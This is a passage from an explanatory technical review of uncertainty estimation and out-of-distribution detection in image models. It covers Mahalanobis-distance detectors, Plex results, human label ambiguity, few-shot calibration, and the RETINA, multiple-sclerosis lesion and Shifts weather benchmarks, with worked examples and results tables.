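Another way to detect unknown classes is to ignore the probabilities and measure how far an image lies from the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this with the features z, the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer:

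1. Run the training images through the network and collect their features.
2. For each known class k, compute the mean μₖ of its features.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features spread around these means.
4. For a new image, compute the distance to each class mean and use the smallest as the score for unfamiliarity:

$$\text{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad U(x) = \min_k \text{MD}_k(z)$$

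The inverse of Σ scales each gap relative to the usual spread in that direction, so a gap counts more where familiar images vary little.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that this works well for far cases but often fails for near ones. They proposed the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole:

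$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

MD₀ uses a single mean and covariance for all training images, regardless of class. The score is again the smallest value across the classes.

Suppose there are two equally common known classes and two features, each with a variance of 1 within each class. The first feature separates the classes, whose means are −3 and 3. The second is brightness, with a mean of 0 for both. A bright but otherwise typical picture of the second class has features (3, 4), so its distance to the nearest class mean is 0² + 4² = 16. A picture of an unknown class with features (0, 0), halfway between the two classes, has a distance of only 3² + 0² = 9. The plain score therefore ranks the picture of the known class as more unusual.

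Across both classes, the first feature has a variance of 10 (1 within the classes and 9 between them). MD₀ is 9/10 + 16 = 16.9 for the bright picture and 0 for the unknown one. The relative distance is therefore 16 − 16.9 = −0.9 for the bright picture and 9 − 0 = 9 for the unknown one, so the unknown picture correctly scores higher. The brightness term cancels because it appears in both distances.

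Real networks have hundreds of features like brightness. Ren and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 and found that CIFAR-10 images differed noticeably from the known images only along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to the distance for known and unknown images, which obscured this difference. Subtracting MD₀ raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

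Neither distance needs a fine-tuned network. Tran and colleagues tested both on frozen pretrained models, which they call *zero-shot* open-set recognition, although the class means still come from labelled training images. The results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 were:

| Plex model | Frozen, Mahalanobis | Frozen, relative Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, JFT | 0.592 | 0.678 | 0.864 |
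| Base, JFT | 0.679 | 0.769 | 0.906 |
| Large, JFT | 0.690 | 0.821 | 0.954 |
| Large, ImageNet-21K | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.934 |

Fine-tuning made a large difference to the JFT model but only a small one to the ImageNet-21K model. ImageNet-21K pretraining was far better when the network was frozen, but JFT pretraining was better after fine-tuning.

The relative distance loses its advantage once a network is fine-tuned. For a Vision Transformer on the same pair of datasets, Ren and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the plain Mahalanobis distance's score from 0.672 to 0.944 and the relative distance's score from 0.799 to 0.931. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help to separate classes, which leaves less to correct for. Tran and colleagues also found the plain distance ahead in the fine-tuned Plex Large, at 0.984 to 0.980.

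Both figures are higher than the 0.954 that Plex gets with MSP. But the plain large model reaches 0.982 with the Mahalanobis distance, so Plex's lead on this task nearly disappears with a better scoring method. The Mahalanobis distance takes longer to compute as the number of classes grows. Tran and colleagues considered it too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and didn't use it there.

Newer pretrained networks have narrowed the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two detectors that need no class labels, over 59 combinations of network and task. One is MD₀, the quantity that Ren and colleagues subtract, with a small adjustment to the covariance. In the example above, MD₀ would get the order wrong.

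The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features of familiar images, which takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The diffusion model estimates s(z), the direction in which features become more probable, and κ(z), a measure of how sharply the probability curves. The detector then computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

If the d features are independent and standard normal, s(z) is −z and κ is d. A typical point has a squared length of about d, so T is about 1. Real features follow more complicated distributions, but familiar images still tend to give similar values of T. The detector flags images with unusual values.

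On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 with a frozen DINOv3, a recent image network pretrained without labels. Plex's best frozen result was 0.915, and it reached 0.954 after fine-tuning, though the two studies prepared images differently and used different detectors. Barkley and colleagues also found that the gap between their two detectors became negligible as the networks improved, for both language and images. With weaker networks, the better detector depended on the dataset. The 2022 finding that the choice of detector matters a lot may therefore apply less to current networks.

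### Ambiguous labels

CIFAR-10H, one of Plex's two tests of label uncertainty, contains human judgements of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), a study of how closely image models match human uncertainty, reports that the dataset has more than 511,000 judgements, or 47 to 63 per image. Each label's probability is its share of the votes for that image. If 31 of 50 people choose "cat", 18 choose "dog" and 1 chooses "frog", the target distribution is 0.62, 0.36 and 0.02.

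Tran and colleagues made ImageNet ReaL-H by averaging raw ratings in the same way, because CIFAR-10 had become too easy to show differences between their models.

On ImageNet ReaL-H, Plex's probabilities were closer to the human distribution than those of any other model except the deep ensemble, which needs more computation. But Plex did worse on CIFAR-10H. Models with a heteroscedastic last layer did better than the plain model, and Tran and colleagues conclude that this layer is particularly helpful for label uncertainty.

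The layer can widen the spread of the "cat" and "dog" scores for blurry pictures of small animals, which divides the probability between the two labels. It can learn this only if the training labels conflict, with some of these pictures labeled "cat" and others "dog". When Tran and colleagues added the layer in fine-tuning, it improved accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but made little difference on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's labels may have too few conflicts to learn from, which could also help explain the weaker result on CIFAR-10H.

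More recent evidence suggests that the uncertainty of ordinary fine-tuned models matches human disagreement poorly. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families, all much smaller than Plex Large. They tested them on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of face photographs for which up to ten people each chose one of eight emotions. They ranked the images by model uncertainty and by human disagreement. The rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was between 0.24 and 0.55. Disagreement among the eight models matched human disagreement only slightly better.

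Singh and Pakrashi also report that on 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of FER+ images, all eight models chose the same label while the human raters were divided. The CIFAR-10H figure probably overstates the problem, because a single dissenting vote out of about 51 counts as division. If each rater had a 1% chance of clicking the wrong label, about 40% of clear images would show some disagreement. The comparison also uses only each model's top label, so eight models that all gave "cat" 60% and "dog" 40% would count as unanimous. The rank correlations, which avoid both flaws, are still low.

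However, much of the human disagreement on CIFAR-10H was not random, as divided votes tended to fall on similar classes, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. The covariance in a heteroscedastic layer can represent this kind of confusion, although Singh and Pakrashi did not test such a layer.

Model uncertainty matched human uncertainty better on FER+ than on CIFAR-10. FER+'s training labels were majority votes, while CIFAR-10's training images each have one label, chosen without a vote. It is hard to know whether the voting caused the difference, since judging emotions is also a more ambiguous task. Training on the vote distributions themselves, as the creators of CIFAR-10H did, is a more direct way to improve the match, but most datasets have no such votes.

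### Few examples

The few-shot tests use 1 to 25 labelled images per class, which for ImageNet means 1,000 to 25,000 images instead of 1.2 million. Tran and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the frozen network's features using logistic regression, which outputs probabilities. Earlier work often used linear regression, which doesn't, so its calibration couldn't be measured in the same way.

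They measured accuracy and calibration on all nine few-shot datasets, but the detection of unknown classes on only two pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against Places365. The pretraining data affected these measures differently:

- **Accuracy:** Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K consistently beat those pretrained on JFT, even though ImageNet-21K is much smaller. Tran and colleagues think it resembles the nine datasets more closely. The order reversed when they fine-tuned on all of ImageNet.
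- **Unknown classes:** ImageNet-21K was again better, and BatchEnsemble gave a noticeable improvement.
- **Calibration:** Neither the size of the pretraining set nor the uncertainty method made much difference.

Pretraining on more images from the same source improved accuracy. With ten examples per ImageNet class, a model pretrained on 300 million JFT images reached 73.0% after 4 million training steps, and one pretrained on 4 billion reached 74.6%.

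The calibration result is more surprising because JFT models had consistently lower calibration error than ImageNet-21K models after ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a linear classifier can fit a handful of examples perfectly. It then makes no training errors from which to learn how often it will be wrong, and better features don't change this. Tran and colleagues call few-shot calibration a remaining challenge.

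Freezing the network can also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, training all the weights was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate with five or more examples per class, although the frozen network did better with one. Some users can't train all the weights. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), which tests calibration with the same kind of linear classifier, reports that developers of medical image models often release only the features and withhold the weights to protect patient data. The study adds that training only the last layer lowers the risk of the overfitting that makes models overconfident.

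### Does uncertainty transfer to a new dataset?

With no labelled examples from a new dataset, there is no classifier for its classes and hence no confidence to measure. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, built a benchmark for this case. A model first learns from ImageNet to output both features and an uncertainty value u(x) for each image. The test then uses new datasets of birds, cars and products for sale online:

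1. Compute the features and the uncertainty of every test image.
2. Find the image with the most similar features. The match is correct if both images belong to the same class.
3. Compute the AUROC with incorrect matches as the positive cases and u(x) as the score.

They call the result R-AUROC.

None of the eleven methods did well. The best average scores were 0.569 and 0.568, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while an ordinary network trained on the new classes reached 0.68. Most models scored above 0.7 for uncertainty on ImageNet, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking on the new datasets (rank correlation 0.09). Performance on the new datasets was more closely related to how often a model gave a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the original (correlation 0.54).

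Kirchhof and colleagues report that ensembles also failed to transfer, but they tested a weak version. To save computation, the ensemble members shared everything except their output layers, so their predictions could differ much less than those of the separately trained networks in a deep ensemble.

On five further datasets with several human labels per image, including CIFAR-10H, models with a higher R-AUROC also tended to have uncertainties closer to human disagreement over ambiguous labels (a rank correlation of 0.80). A developer could therefore use R-AUROC to get some idea of how well a model matches human disagreement without collecting repeated labels.

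One of the two best methods was *loss prediction*. It adds a small network that takes the features e(x) and learns to predict the main model's loss on each image, by minimising

$$\big(u(e(x)) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(y, f(x))\big)^2$$

where f(x) is the model's prediction and y is the correct label. The follow-up study by Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, found that training both networks together made the features worse. They therefore froze the main network and trained only the small one. Since the features no longer changed, they could compute them once and store them, which cut the training time for a large model from 18 days to under two and a half hours. They also trained the small network to rank images by loss instead of predicting its exact value, because a new task may measure loss on a different scale.

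Uncertainties pretrained on ImageNet-21K transferred well to 11 of 12 unseen datasets, with R-AUROC values of up to 0.758, compared with 0.791 on the pretraining data. Transfer was better for datasets that resembled ImageNet-21K. The uncertainties are learned only as a ranking, not as probabilities, so a user can't tell from them how often the model will be wrong.

These uncertainties seem to be almost entirely aleatoric. They rose when Kirchhof and colleagues blurred images or covered parts of them, and they were higher for the ImageNet ReaL-H images that people found ambiguous (AUROC 0.701). But they were about the same on unseen datasets as on the training data, so they would be of little use for detecting unknown classes. The URL study had likewise found that methods good at detecting unfamiliar data were not necessarily good at ranking errors within a new dataset.

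Even pretrained uncertainties may be unreliable on images very different from those they were learned from. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) tested them on images of the Earth's surface. Uncertainties learned from ImageNet ranked errors worse than random values would have, although ImageNet features were about as accurate as features learned from Earth observation data. Uncertainties learned from Earth observation data transferred well to other Earth observation datasets.

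## How do models fare on medical images from new hospitals and countries?

Medical scans look very different from the web images used to train most pretrained vision models. They also vary between hospitals, because equipment and patients differ. Band and colleagues built RETINA, the benchmark of retina scans in Plex's suite, to test whether a model's uncertainty estimates stay reliable when the hospital or the patients change. The task is to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness.

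### The RETINA benchmark

A medical expert graded each scan from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). The model only has to decide whether the disease threatens the patient's sight, which means grade 2 or higher. International guidelines recommend that patients with these grades see an eye specialist.

The training data are 35,126 scans from EyePACS, a collection from the United States. Another 42,670 EyePACS scans serve as familiar test data. Of these test scans, 19.2% show sight-threatening disease, so a model that never predicted such disease would be 80.8% accurate.

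The benchmark has two shifts:

- **Country Shift:** The test data are 2,929 scans from APTOS, a collection from India with different equipment and a different patient population. The images are noisier, and some are blurred or dark.
- **Severity Shift:** The models train on 33,545 US scans of grades 0 to 2, then face 3,524 scans of grades 3 and 4. Severe disease can have signs that the training scans lack, such as bleeding inside the eye.

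Plex's suite lists Severity Shift under unknown classes, but the correct answer for every severe scan is "sight-threatening", which is one of the model's two labels. Accuracy on these scans is therefore the share of severe cases that the model catches, and a model that labeled every scan "sight-threatening" would score 100%. Band and colleagues expect a good model to classify these scans correctly but to be less certain about them.

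The referral test is selective prediction by total uncertainty, with the rejected scans going to a doctor.

### Results for Bayesian methods and ensembles

All the models in the original benchmark are ResNet-50 networks without pretraining. Band and colleagues tried at least 32 configurations per method, chose the best one using US validation scans, and retrained it with six random seeds. Besides a plain network, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, they tested four kinds of variational inference:

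- *Mean-field* inference fits a separate bell curve to each weight.
- *Radial* inference changes how the method draws samples from those curves.
- *Rank-1* inference keeps one fixed weight matrix per layer and puts distributions on two vectors that rescale it, much as BatchEnsemble does with fixed vectors.
- *Function-space* inference compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of distributions over its weights.

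Earlier studies often compared an ensemble with a single Bayesian network, which gave the ensemble an advantage. Band and colleagues therefore also built ensembles of each Bayesian method. Every ensemble has three members. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the share of scans sent to a doctor.

| Method | US (0%) | US (50%) | India (0%) | India (50%) | India (70%) | Severe (0%) | Severe (50%) |
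|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 74.4 | 93.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 74.5 | 89.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 99.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout ensemble | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 99.4 |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.6 | 97.1 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 69.3 | 86.3 |
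| Mean-field ensemble | 87.8 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 73.5 | 87.4 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.3 | 96.9 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 69.7 | 81.6 |

Monte Carlo dropout did best on US scans and was far ahead on severe disease. A single plain network caught 74.4% of severe cases, and a deep ensemble, which averages three such networks, caught only 74.5%.

On Indian scans, the ranking of the methods depended on whether some scans were referred to a doctor. Without referral, the seven methods in the table were within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. With half of the scans referred, the mean-field ensemble reached 93.7%, while the Monte Carlo dropout ensemble rose only from 87.6% to 88.0%. The mean-field ensemble was the least accurate method in the table on US scans, so a team that chose its model by US accuracy would have rejected it.

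The benchmark also tests whether uncertainty alone can separate severe scans from milder ones. The radial ensemble did this best, with an AUROC of 0.797, but it caught only 54.4% of severe cases. Choosing a model on this test alone would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst for patients with severe disease. The Monte Carlo dropout ensemble had an AUROC of 0.383, so it tended to be *more* certain about severe scans than about milder ones, but this did little harm because it was usually right about the severe scans.

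### The 2019 version

RETINA extends a benchmark from *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, by Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019). At the time, researchers mostly compared Bayesian methods on small tables of data with 4 to 16 input features. A ranking based on those tables had placed mean-field inference above Monte Carlo dropout. Filos and colleagues wanted to know whether that order would hold for large medical images.

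The networks had about 2.5 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as ResNet-50, and each method was run with nine seeds. With half of the US scans referred, Monte Carlo dropout reached 91.3% accuracy and mean-field inference 88.1%, although the two were equally accurate without referral. An ensemble of dropout networks did best everywhere, including on Indian scans, where referring half of them raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%.

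The two versions of the benchmark therefore give different results on Indian scans. In 2019, referral helped the dropout ensemble most, but it hardly helped with RETINA's larger networks and different image processing. The gain from an uncertainty method seems to depend on the network it is used with, so neither result is a safe guide to a new architecture.

### Why referral can stop helping

Let A(τ) be the accuracy on the scans that remain after the most uncertain fraction τ has gone to a doctor. Let a(τ) be the accuracy on the scans next in line for referral. The slope of the accuracy curve is then

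$$A'(\tau) = \frac{A(\tau) - a(\tau)}{1-\tau}$$

Referring the next scans in line raises accuracy on the rest only if the model is wrong about those scans more often than about the rest. If it is wrong about them less often, that accuracy falls.

On Indian scans, the plain network's error rate fell and then rose as more scans were referred to a doctor. Its accuracy of 86.2% corresponds to about 404 errors in 2,929 scans. Referring the most uncertain half leaves about 182 errors among 1,465 scans, an error rate of 12.4%. Referring 70% leaves about 128 errors among 879 scans, or 14.6%, because the additional scans referred had an error rate of only about 9%. Referring 70% at random would leave about 121 errors, slightly fewer than the network did. The mean-field ensemble would leave about 53 at the same referral rate.

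Tran and colleagues found that accuracy on Indian scans also did not rise steadily with the referral rate for their large pretrained models. They explain that, past a certain rate, the models are underconfident about correct predictions and overconfident about mistakes. They did not see this on US scans or on scans of severe disease.

The models' uncertainty also did not reveal that the Indian scans were unfamiliar. When Band and colleagues used uncertainty to tell Indian scans from US ones, the plain network had an AUROC of 0.376. Given a random scan from each country, it was more certain about the Indian one 62% of the time. The mean-field and rank-1 ensembles, which gained most from referral, had AUROCs of 0.524 and 0.489. They were about equally certain about scans from both countries, so their uncertainty could not be used to detect the change either.

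One possible cause is that the two collections contain different proportions of healthy and diseased eyes. To check this, Band and colleagues resampled the Indian scans so that each disease grade was as common as in the US data. Referral worked slightly better, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on US scans. The team suspects differences in cameras or patients, though the benchmark cannot distinguish between these causes.

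Image processing also affected the results. The benchmark evens out the colours in each scan by subtracting a blurred copy of it. Changing the amount of blur raised the deep ensemble's accuracy at 70% referral from 90.1% to 91.7%, a gain as large as many of the gaps between methods.

### What this means for a clinic

When accuracy rises steadily with referral, a clinic can use the curve to find the smallest referral rate that reaches a target such as 95% accuracy, or the accuracy it can expect if its doctors have time for only 20% of the scans. But a clinic in India that relied on a curve from US patients would overestimate its accuracy. Suppose it uses the Monte Carlo dropout ensemble and refers half of its scans to doctors who are always right. Based on the US results, it would expect an overall accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.978 = 98.9%. On the Indian scans, overall accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 ×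 0.880 = 94.0%, with more than five times as many mistakes.

Referring more scans would still raise overall accuracy because doctors would check more of them. But the unchecked scans would be no safer. They include diseased eyes that the model confidently labels healthy. Band and colleagues consider these errors particularly dangerous because no doctor gets the chance to correct them.

The usual measure of diagnostic quality does not reveal the problem. It is also an AUROC, but for detecting diseased eyes instead of the model's own errors. For the plain network, it rose from 0.874 on US scans to 0.922 on Indian ones. Britain's National Health Service recommends that an automated system detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and correctly clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the Monte Carlo dropout models met this standard on US scans, but nearly all the models met it on Indian scans. A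 regulator who looked only at these figures could conclude that the models were safer in India.

A modest number of local scans can help. Band and colleagues repeated the experiment using 733 further Indian scans to choose between configurations, but not for training. The function-space ensemble's area under the accuracy-rejection curve on Indian scans rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, and the radial ensemble's from 80.8% to 94.6%. The deep ensemble did not improve. However, the function-space ensemble's accuracy on US scans fell from 90.6% to 89.2%.

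### Large pretrained models

Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their large Vision Transformers on the same US scans. They took the Monte Carlo dropout ensemble as the best model without pretraining. The table also includes two other models from the original benchmark. "Log-loss" is another name for negative log-likelihood.

| Model | US accuracy | US log-loss | India accuracy | India log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
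| Plain ResNet-50 | 88.6% | 1.27 | 86.2% | 2.68 |
| Monte Carlo dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 0.25 | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.6% | 0.28 | 88.9% | 0.58 |
| Plain Large, JFT | 88.7% | 0.30 | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plain Large, ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 0.32 | 87.2% | 0.59 |
| Plex Large, JFT | 90.0% | 0.28 | 88.8% | 0.45 |
| Plex Large, ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 0.28 | 88.4% | 0.44 |

On US scans, the dropout ensemble beat every pretrained model. Tran and colleagues suggest that retina scans differ too much from web images for pretraining to help. On Indian scans, however, Plex was ahead by 1.2 percentage points and had less than half the log-loss. Pretraining on web images may therefore make a model more robust to unfamiliar data even when it does not improve accuracy on familiar data.

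The accuracy gap on Indian scans is small, about 35 of the 2,929 scans, and sampling error alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 points. The function-space ensemble, which Tran and colleagues left out of their comparison, matches Plex with 88.9%, but a developer with only US scans would have had no reason to choose it over the dropout ensemble. Plex's advantage in log-loss is larger and also holds against the function-space ensemble, at 0.45 against 0.58. That advantage disappears if the developer can use Indian scans to choose the ensembles' configurations, which lowers the log-loss to 0.42 for the function-space ensemble and 0.34 for the radial ensemble, though Plex's configuration was not chosen this way.

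Accuracy and log-loss put some of these models in opposite orders. The plain JFT model is the least accurate in the table on Indian scans, at 85.5%, yet its log-loss of 0.49 is much better than the dropout ensemble's 0.92. The reason is that log-loss depends on how confident the mistakes are. Consider two models that each diagnose 100 scans:

- Model C makes 12 mistakes and is 99.9% confident every time. Each mistake costs −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9, and its average log-loss is 0.83.
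- Model D makes 15 mistakes and is 80% confident every time. Each mistake costs −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6, and its average log-loss is 0.43.

Model D is wrong more often but has about half the log-loss. Assigning every scan a probability of 50% would give a log-loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the dropout ensemble's probabilities on Indian scans were worse than that by this measure, even though 87.6% of its diagnoses were right. On Plex's scale from 0 to 100, a log-loss of 0.92 with two labels becomes −33.

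The same comparison suggests that pretraining improved confidence estimates more than accuracy. The plain ResNet-50 and the plain JFT model were almost equally accurate in both countries, but the ResNet's log-loss was more than four times the JFT model's on US scans and more than five times on Indian ones. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because the models also differ in architecture and size, and the two teams selected configurations by different measures (diagnostic AUROC for the ResNet and the accuracy-rejection curve for the pretrained models).

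The results for referral are less favourable to Plex. The table shows the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, in percent. The pretrained models in it were all trained first on ImageNet-21K.

| Model | US scans | Indian scans | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout ensemble | 97.3 | 89.0 | 97.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.5 | 91.0 | 89.3 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 96.2 | 92.8 | 84.5 |
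| Plain Large | 96.2 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| Plain Large with heteroscedastic layer | 96.3 | 91.2 | 96.9 |
| Plex Large | 96.3 | 90.4 | 96.9 |

Plex beat the dropout ensemble on Indian scans but lost to the ordinary deep ensemble and the rank-1 ensemble, neither of which had pretraining. Plex was more consistent than the rank-1 ensemble, which led on Indian scans but did badly on severe disease, where Plex came close to the best model. The heteroscedastic layer alone did at least as well as the full Plex model in all three columns, so BatchEnsemble appears to have added nothing to referral on this dataset. One reason could be that some retina grades are wrong, and the heteroscedastic layer is suited to noisy labels.

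### Brain lesions in multiple sclerosis

In the retina benchmark, data from a new country hardly affected accuracy but made the uncertainty estimates much less useful. For brain scans, a new hospital made the predictions themselves worse. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) adds two tasks to a benchmark of shifted data, one of which is to find brain lesions caused by multiple sclerosis. Doctors use these lesions to diagnose the disease and follow its progress, but marking them by hand is slow, and experts often disagree.

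Each patient has a three-dimensional magnetic resonance scan. The model labels every voxel, a small cube of the image, as lesion or healthy tissue. The training set has only 33 scans, from three French cities (Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon) and from Best in the Netherlands. Another 33 scans from the same places serve as familiar test data. The shifted data are 25 development scans from Ljubljana in Slovenia and 74 test scans from Lausanne in Switzerland. The Lausanne scans are private, so other researchers can test their software on them only by submitting it.

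The places differ in scanner model, magnetic field strength, image resolution and their rules for marking lesions. Seven experts marked each French scan, compared with two in Lausanne. The same tissue might therefore count as a lesion in one hospital but not in another, so the change between places is not a pure covariate shift. Part of any drop in the scores could come from differences in the human labels.

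The usual measure of success is the Dice coefficient, the overlap between the voxels P that the model marks and the voxels G that the experts mark:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

If the experts mark 100 voxels and the model marks 80, of which 60 are correct, the score is (2 × 60) / (100 + 80) = 0.67. Patients with more lesion tissue tend to get higher scores, so Malinin and colleagues use a version that corrects for this.

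To test the uncertainty estimates, the tester replaces the model's labels with the correct ones, starting with the most uncertain voxels, and plots the remaining error as an *error-retention curve*. A smaller area under the curve is better. As with the accuracy-rejection curve, the area reflects both the model's accuracy and how well it ranks voxels by uncertainty.

The baselines are the U-Net, a convolutional network common in medical imaging, and UNETR, which replaces half of the U-Net with a Transformer. Each deep ensemble has five members, and the dropout ensemble averages five passes through one network.

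| Model | Overlap, familiar (%) | Overlap, Lausanne (%) | Error area, familiar | Error area, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single | 67.6 | 55.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| U-Net, deep ensemble | 68.9 | 57.5 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| U-Net trained with dropout, single | 63.9 | 54.4 | 2.66 | 9.71 |
| U-Net, dropout ensemble | 61.8 | 50.1 | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| UNETR, single | 69.3 | 56.8 | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| UNETR, deep ensemble | 71.4 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

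Every model's overlap score fell by 9 to 13 percentage points on the images from Lausanne. UNETR scored higher than the U-Net in both settings but dropped about as much, so the newer architecture improved overlap without making the model more robust to a new hospital.

The benefit of ensembles is much clearer in the error area than in the overlap. In Lausanne, combining five UNETR networks raised the overlap by only 2.7 points but reduced the area by more than half, from 6.47 to 2.88. The dropout ensemble had a smaller area than the single dropout network even though its overlap was lower. Malinin and colleagues conclude that a less robust model can still be competitive if its uncertainty is informative.

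Some of this gain may come from how the voxels were ranked rather than from averaging several networks. The single models ranked voxels by the entropy of their predictions, while the ensembles used a measure of disagreement between members. A single network has no members to compare, so it could not use that measure, but the ensembles could have used entropy. Without that test, it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

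Ranking voxels well by uncertainty is also not enough to make a useful tool. Malinin and colleagues think uncertainty could help experts read scans faster by pointing them to the doubtful areas. But they do not know how best to show doctors the uncertainty of each voxel without distracting them, or how a clinical trial should measure the benefit.

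## What happens on shifted weather, translation and driving data?

*Shifts*, the benchmark that Shifts 2.0 extends, tests models on forecasting the weather, translating English into Russian and predicting the movements of nearby vehicles. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) built it with researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and other institutions, using data from Yandex, a Russian technology company.

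Malinin and colleagues hold that a model's uncertainty should rise with the likelihood and size of its errors, whether or not a shift in the data caused them. A common test checks whether uncertainty is higher on shifted data than on familiar data, which they consider incomplete. For example, a model trained on Moscow traffic should be confident when it correctly predicts that a car on an empty road in Tel Aviv will drive straight on, even though the city is new. It should be uncertain about a rare manoeuvre in Moscow that it may fail to predict. They therefore score each model on a mixture of familiar and shifted data, without marking which inputs are which.

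The baselines are ensembles, which tend to improve both predictions and uncertainty estimates, work for any task and don't require knowing the shift in advance. Their members are trained on each task's own training data, and none is a large pretrained model like Plex. The results therefore show how ensembles perform under these shifts, but not whether pretraining would help.

### Two retention curves

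The *error-retention curve* from the brain-lesion test plots the average error against the share of predictions kept as the tester replaces the most uncertain ones with correct answers. Suppose a model makes four temperature forecasts that are off by 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3 degrees. The average squared error is (0.25 + 0.25 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 3.375. If the model is most uncertain about its worst forecast, replacing that one lowers the average to (0.25 + 0.25 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 1.125, but if it is most uncertain about one of its best forecasts, the average hardly changes.

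The *F1-retention curve* first divides the predictions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A temperature forecast is acceptable if it is within one degree, since most people can't feel a smaller difference. At each point on the curve, the tester computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P is the share of the kept predictions that are acceptable, and R is the share of all acceptable predictions that the tester has kept. The table compares a model that is most uncertain about its worst forecasts with one that has the order exactly backwards.

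| Forecasts kept | Average error, right order | Average error, backwards | F1, right order | F1, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 3.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.75 | 2.63 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

A larger area under the F1 curve is better. Even a perfect order can't give an area of 1, because the curve falls to 0 when the tester keeps nothing.

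With a random order, the error curve would on average be a straight line down to 0, and its area would be half the average error, which is 1.69 here. Comparing a model's area with this value shows how much its uncertainty contributes. The F1 curve is more useful when most errors are about the same size, because the order in which the tester replaces them then has little effect on the average error.

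### Weather: from mild climates to snow

The weather data have 10 million rows, collected between September 2018 and September 2019 from about 8,000 weather stations. Each row has 123 features, most of them outputs of three forecasting systems. The model predicts either the air temperature or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation.

The training set covers tropical, dry and mild climates from September to early April. The shifted test set covers snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July. The main baseline is an ensemble of ten CatBoost models, which combine thousands of decision trees. Malinin and colleagues also tested the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. The temperature error is the square root of the average squared error, in degrees Celsius.

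| Model | Temperature error, familiar | Temperature error, shifted | Precipitation accuracy, familiar | Precipitation accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single | 1.60 | 2.60 | 66.7% | 44.5% |
| CatBoost, ensemble | 1.52 | 2.37 | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| FT-Transformer, single | 1.62 | 2.40 | 67.0% | 45.9% |
| FT-Transformer, ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 68.6% | 48.0% |

The shift explains only part of the drop. When Malinin and colleagues added training data from the missing climates and the later months, the CatBoost ensemble's accuracy on the shifted test set rose from 46.7% to 53.0%. Its accuracy on familiar climates was then 66.7%, so the gap narrowed from 21.5 percentage points to 13.7. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from weather that is harder to classify, although the added data may not have covered every combination of climate and season.

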